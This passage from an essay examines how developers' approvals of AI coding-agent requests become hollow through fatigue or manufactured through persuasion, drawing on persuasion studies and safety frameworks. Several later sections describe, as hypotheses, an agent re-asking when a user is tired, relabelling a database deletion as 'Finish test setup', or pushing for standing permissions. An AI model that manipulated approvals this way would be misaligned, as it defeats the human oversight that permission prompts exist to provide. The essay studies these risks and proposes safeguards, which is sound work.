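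Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The fading is less reassuring for consent than for politics. If an agent talks a developer into an "always allow" rule, she may change her mind within weeks, but the rule stays in her settings until she removes it.

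The experiments involved paid volunteers, strangers and low stakes, and nobody tried to get an unsafe request approved. A 14-minute policy debate also differs greatly from a dialog that someone answers in seconds. Still, current systems out-argued experts in text, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that such systems could also win approvals people would otherwise refuse.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested persuasion through speech rather than text. In the study, 616 people talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a contested political topic. The model persuaded them most when its instructions matched the position it already leaned towards.

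A short warning can reduce how much an AI system persuades people. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to an AI system that was trying to change their political views. Some first read that such systems can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%, but the reduction averaged only about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would argue made no significant further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

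### A threshold nobody has agreed on

If machines already out-argue champion debaters, they could be called highly persuasive now. Whether they have crossed a threshold depends on where it is set, and AI developers disagree even about whether to track one.

Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to the capabilities its safety framework monitors. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the term covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The definition gives no threshold for a substantial change. Google DeepMind (2026) still described this capability level as "exploratory".

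OpenAI, by contrast, no longer tracks persuasion in its safety framework. An early version rated it from low to critical, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas. According to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which opposes the change, OpenAI explained that it deals with political manipulation through its usage rules. Shyam Krishna, of the research institute RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

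The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing. But this risk is hard to assess with a single score. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, a model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for donations. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

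Part of the explanation is that some models refuse manipulative tasks, such as playing a con artist, and so score badly even if they would have been good at them. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect both ability and willingness. The tests mostly used other AI models as the audience, so they also don't settle how people would respond. A threshold on any one of these tests would be a poor guide to whether a system could persuade a developer to hand over her passwords.

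### The decisions people still weigh

The strongest reply to the claim that routine matters more is that people save their judgement for decisions they can see are serious. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands, though there are several possible reasons for this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve requests that didn't fit the task. Of those surveyed, 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything.

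Despite routine, these people still consider some requests, so an agent could persuade them. One interviewee, who had seen an agent ask to delete an entire drive, now responds to such requests by asking, "why do you want to delete this?" Consent is supposed to involve this kind of scrutiny. But the question gives the agent a chance to persuade that it wouldn't get from someone who approves without reading, and a persuasive agent could supply a dozen plausible reasons in under a second.

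One yes that gives an agent administrator rights may matter more than a hundred careless yeses to harmless commands, so persuasion could cause much of the damage even if it accounts for few bad approvals. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the surveys of developers measured how much of the damage comes from persuasion and how much from careless approval.

However, people can save their judgement for serious requests only if those requests look serious, and Anthropic's planted command appeared in the same kind of box as routine requests. Persuasion probably matters most for decisions that people recognise as important, while routine probably causes most of the harm in important decisions they don't recognise as such.

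### Hollow and manufactured consent compared

Hollow and manufactured consent call for different tests and different remedies.

| | Hollow consent | Manufactured consent |
|---|---|---|
| What fails in the person | She doesn't judge the request | She may try to judge it, but someone's influence overwhelms or bypasses her judgement |
| Who is responsible | Often several parties, such as the people who designed the prompts and the employer who relies on the answers | Mainly whoever used the influence, or set up a system to use it |
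| Would a planted request reveal it? | Yes, a plain one would | Only if the same influence came with it |
| What repairs it | Fewer and more distinctive requests, limits on what an agent can do, or another reviewer | Warnings, independent information, time to reconsider, or a ban on the tactic |

Responsibility is harder to assign for hollow consent than for manufactured consent, which usually has a culprit, because nobody may have intended the consent to become hollow. But an employer is harder to excuse if it knows that its developers approve nearly everything and still treats each approval as a safety check. Manufactured consent is difficult to judge when an agent starts manipulating people although nobody told it to. The blame would then presumably fall on the companies that built and deployed it.

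Planted commands that come without an argument can't detect manufactured consent, because a careful developer might refuse every one and still give in to an agent that argued with her. Researchers could test for it by showing two groups the same bad request, one with an argument and one without, and comparing how often each group agrees. They would have to choose a request that people have no good reason to approve. Otherwise, a higher approval rate might only show that the argument gave people good reasons to agree. Hackenburg's results raise the same doubt, because the study measured how far views moved but not how much of the movement came from sound information.

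The remedies can also conflict. Asking less often doesn't protect someone whom an agent manipulates in a single conversation. A warning about manipulation might work well the first time but badly the fortieth, since people stop noticing repeated warnings. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning before one conversation. Being able to undo an action helps in both cases, because the developer's reason for agreeing matters less if she can reverse the action.

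### When the requester controls the asking

Suppose a developer has refused to let her agent empty a test database. The agent asks again when she is trying to leave work, right after twenty harmless prompts, and this time describes the action as "Finish test setup". She clicks Yes. The agent made no argument, but it chose when and how often to ask and what to call the action. Her yes is hollow because she didn't judge the request. It is also manufactured if the agent arranged things to keep her from judging it.

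Companies already use the layout of cookie banners to steer people toward agreeing, and experiments have shown that it works. Websites usually can't do much more, because a banner is the same for everyone and appears when the page loads.

The idea that agents will exploit fatigue in this way is conjecture. In the experiments on banners and planted commands, people designed the requests, and no machine chose the timing or wording to win a yes. Some real incidents look similar to the user. One of Salerno's interviewees approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. But an agent can misdescribe its actions by mistake, and there is no sign that this one was trying to mislead anyone.

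Consent could plausibly become empty before machines are highly persuasive, without anyone intending it. If a company trained an agent to finish tasks with as few refusals as possible, the agent might learn that people agree more often late in the day, or when a request is described in short, reassuring terms. It could learn this from a record of which requests had succeeded, without understanding why. A company that watched only the approval rate might mistake the change for an improvement.

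Fatigue and argument don't necessarily strengthen each other. A developer who has stopped reading requests can't be persuaded by a good argument for deleting a database, although she may approve the deletion anyway. The two might work better in turn. While she is alert, an agent could persuade her to grant a standing permission, so that it never has to ask again. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to evaluate its claims. If so, part of its persuasive power comes from giving people more than they can evaluate, which is also how consent fatigue works.

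The obvious protection is to take these choices away from whoever is seeking approval. The software that displays a prompt could write its own description of what the command does and mark any request the user has already refused. A limit on asking again, like the one European governments want for cookie banners, would also help. A persuasive agent could still argue for the action in conversation, but it couldn't rename the action or wait until the user was tired.

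### Gradual or sudden loss

In Hackenburg's results, persuasive effects rise in modest steps from ordinary members of the public, through debaters, to AI systems. Nothing there looks like the sudden change from safe to helpless that the idea of a persuasion threshold suggests. Among people who initially opposed a policy, between 24% and 34% supported it after talking to a human, depending on the group, and 48% did after talking to an AI. That is a large difference, but about half of the opponents still did not support the policy after talking to an AI.

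It is harder to tell whether routine weakens judgement gradually or stops it suddenly, because we can't trace the decline from Anthropic's two averages, about 17% early in a session and about 5% late.

A smooth average could hide sudden changes. Suppose 17 of 100 testers would refuse a dangerous command at the start, and 12 of them suddenly stop reading at different points over the next 50 prompts. The refusal rate would fall by about one percentage point every four prompts, although nobody's attention had declined gradually. The average could look the same if all 17 had slowly become less careful. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so their answers can't distinguish between these possibilities.

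To find out, researchers would have to test the same person repeatedly and vary the timing at random. Vance's app-store experiment came closer, since each student saw about 26 risky warnings on average over three weeks. The students' individual records might show whether they drifted or gave up. If researchers planted many dangerous commands in a coding session, testers who caught one would start looking for others, and the session would no longer resemble ordinary coding.

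Whether people stop reviewing requests suddenly or gradually would affect what software should do. If they stop suddenly, a program could detect when someone starts approving long commands faster than anyone could read them, and then stop accepting quick answers. This wouldn't work if they stop gradually, because there is no such moment to detect.
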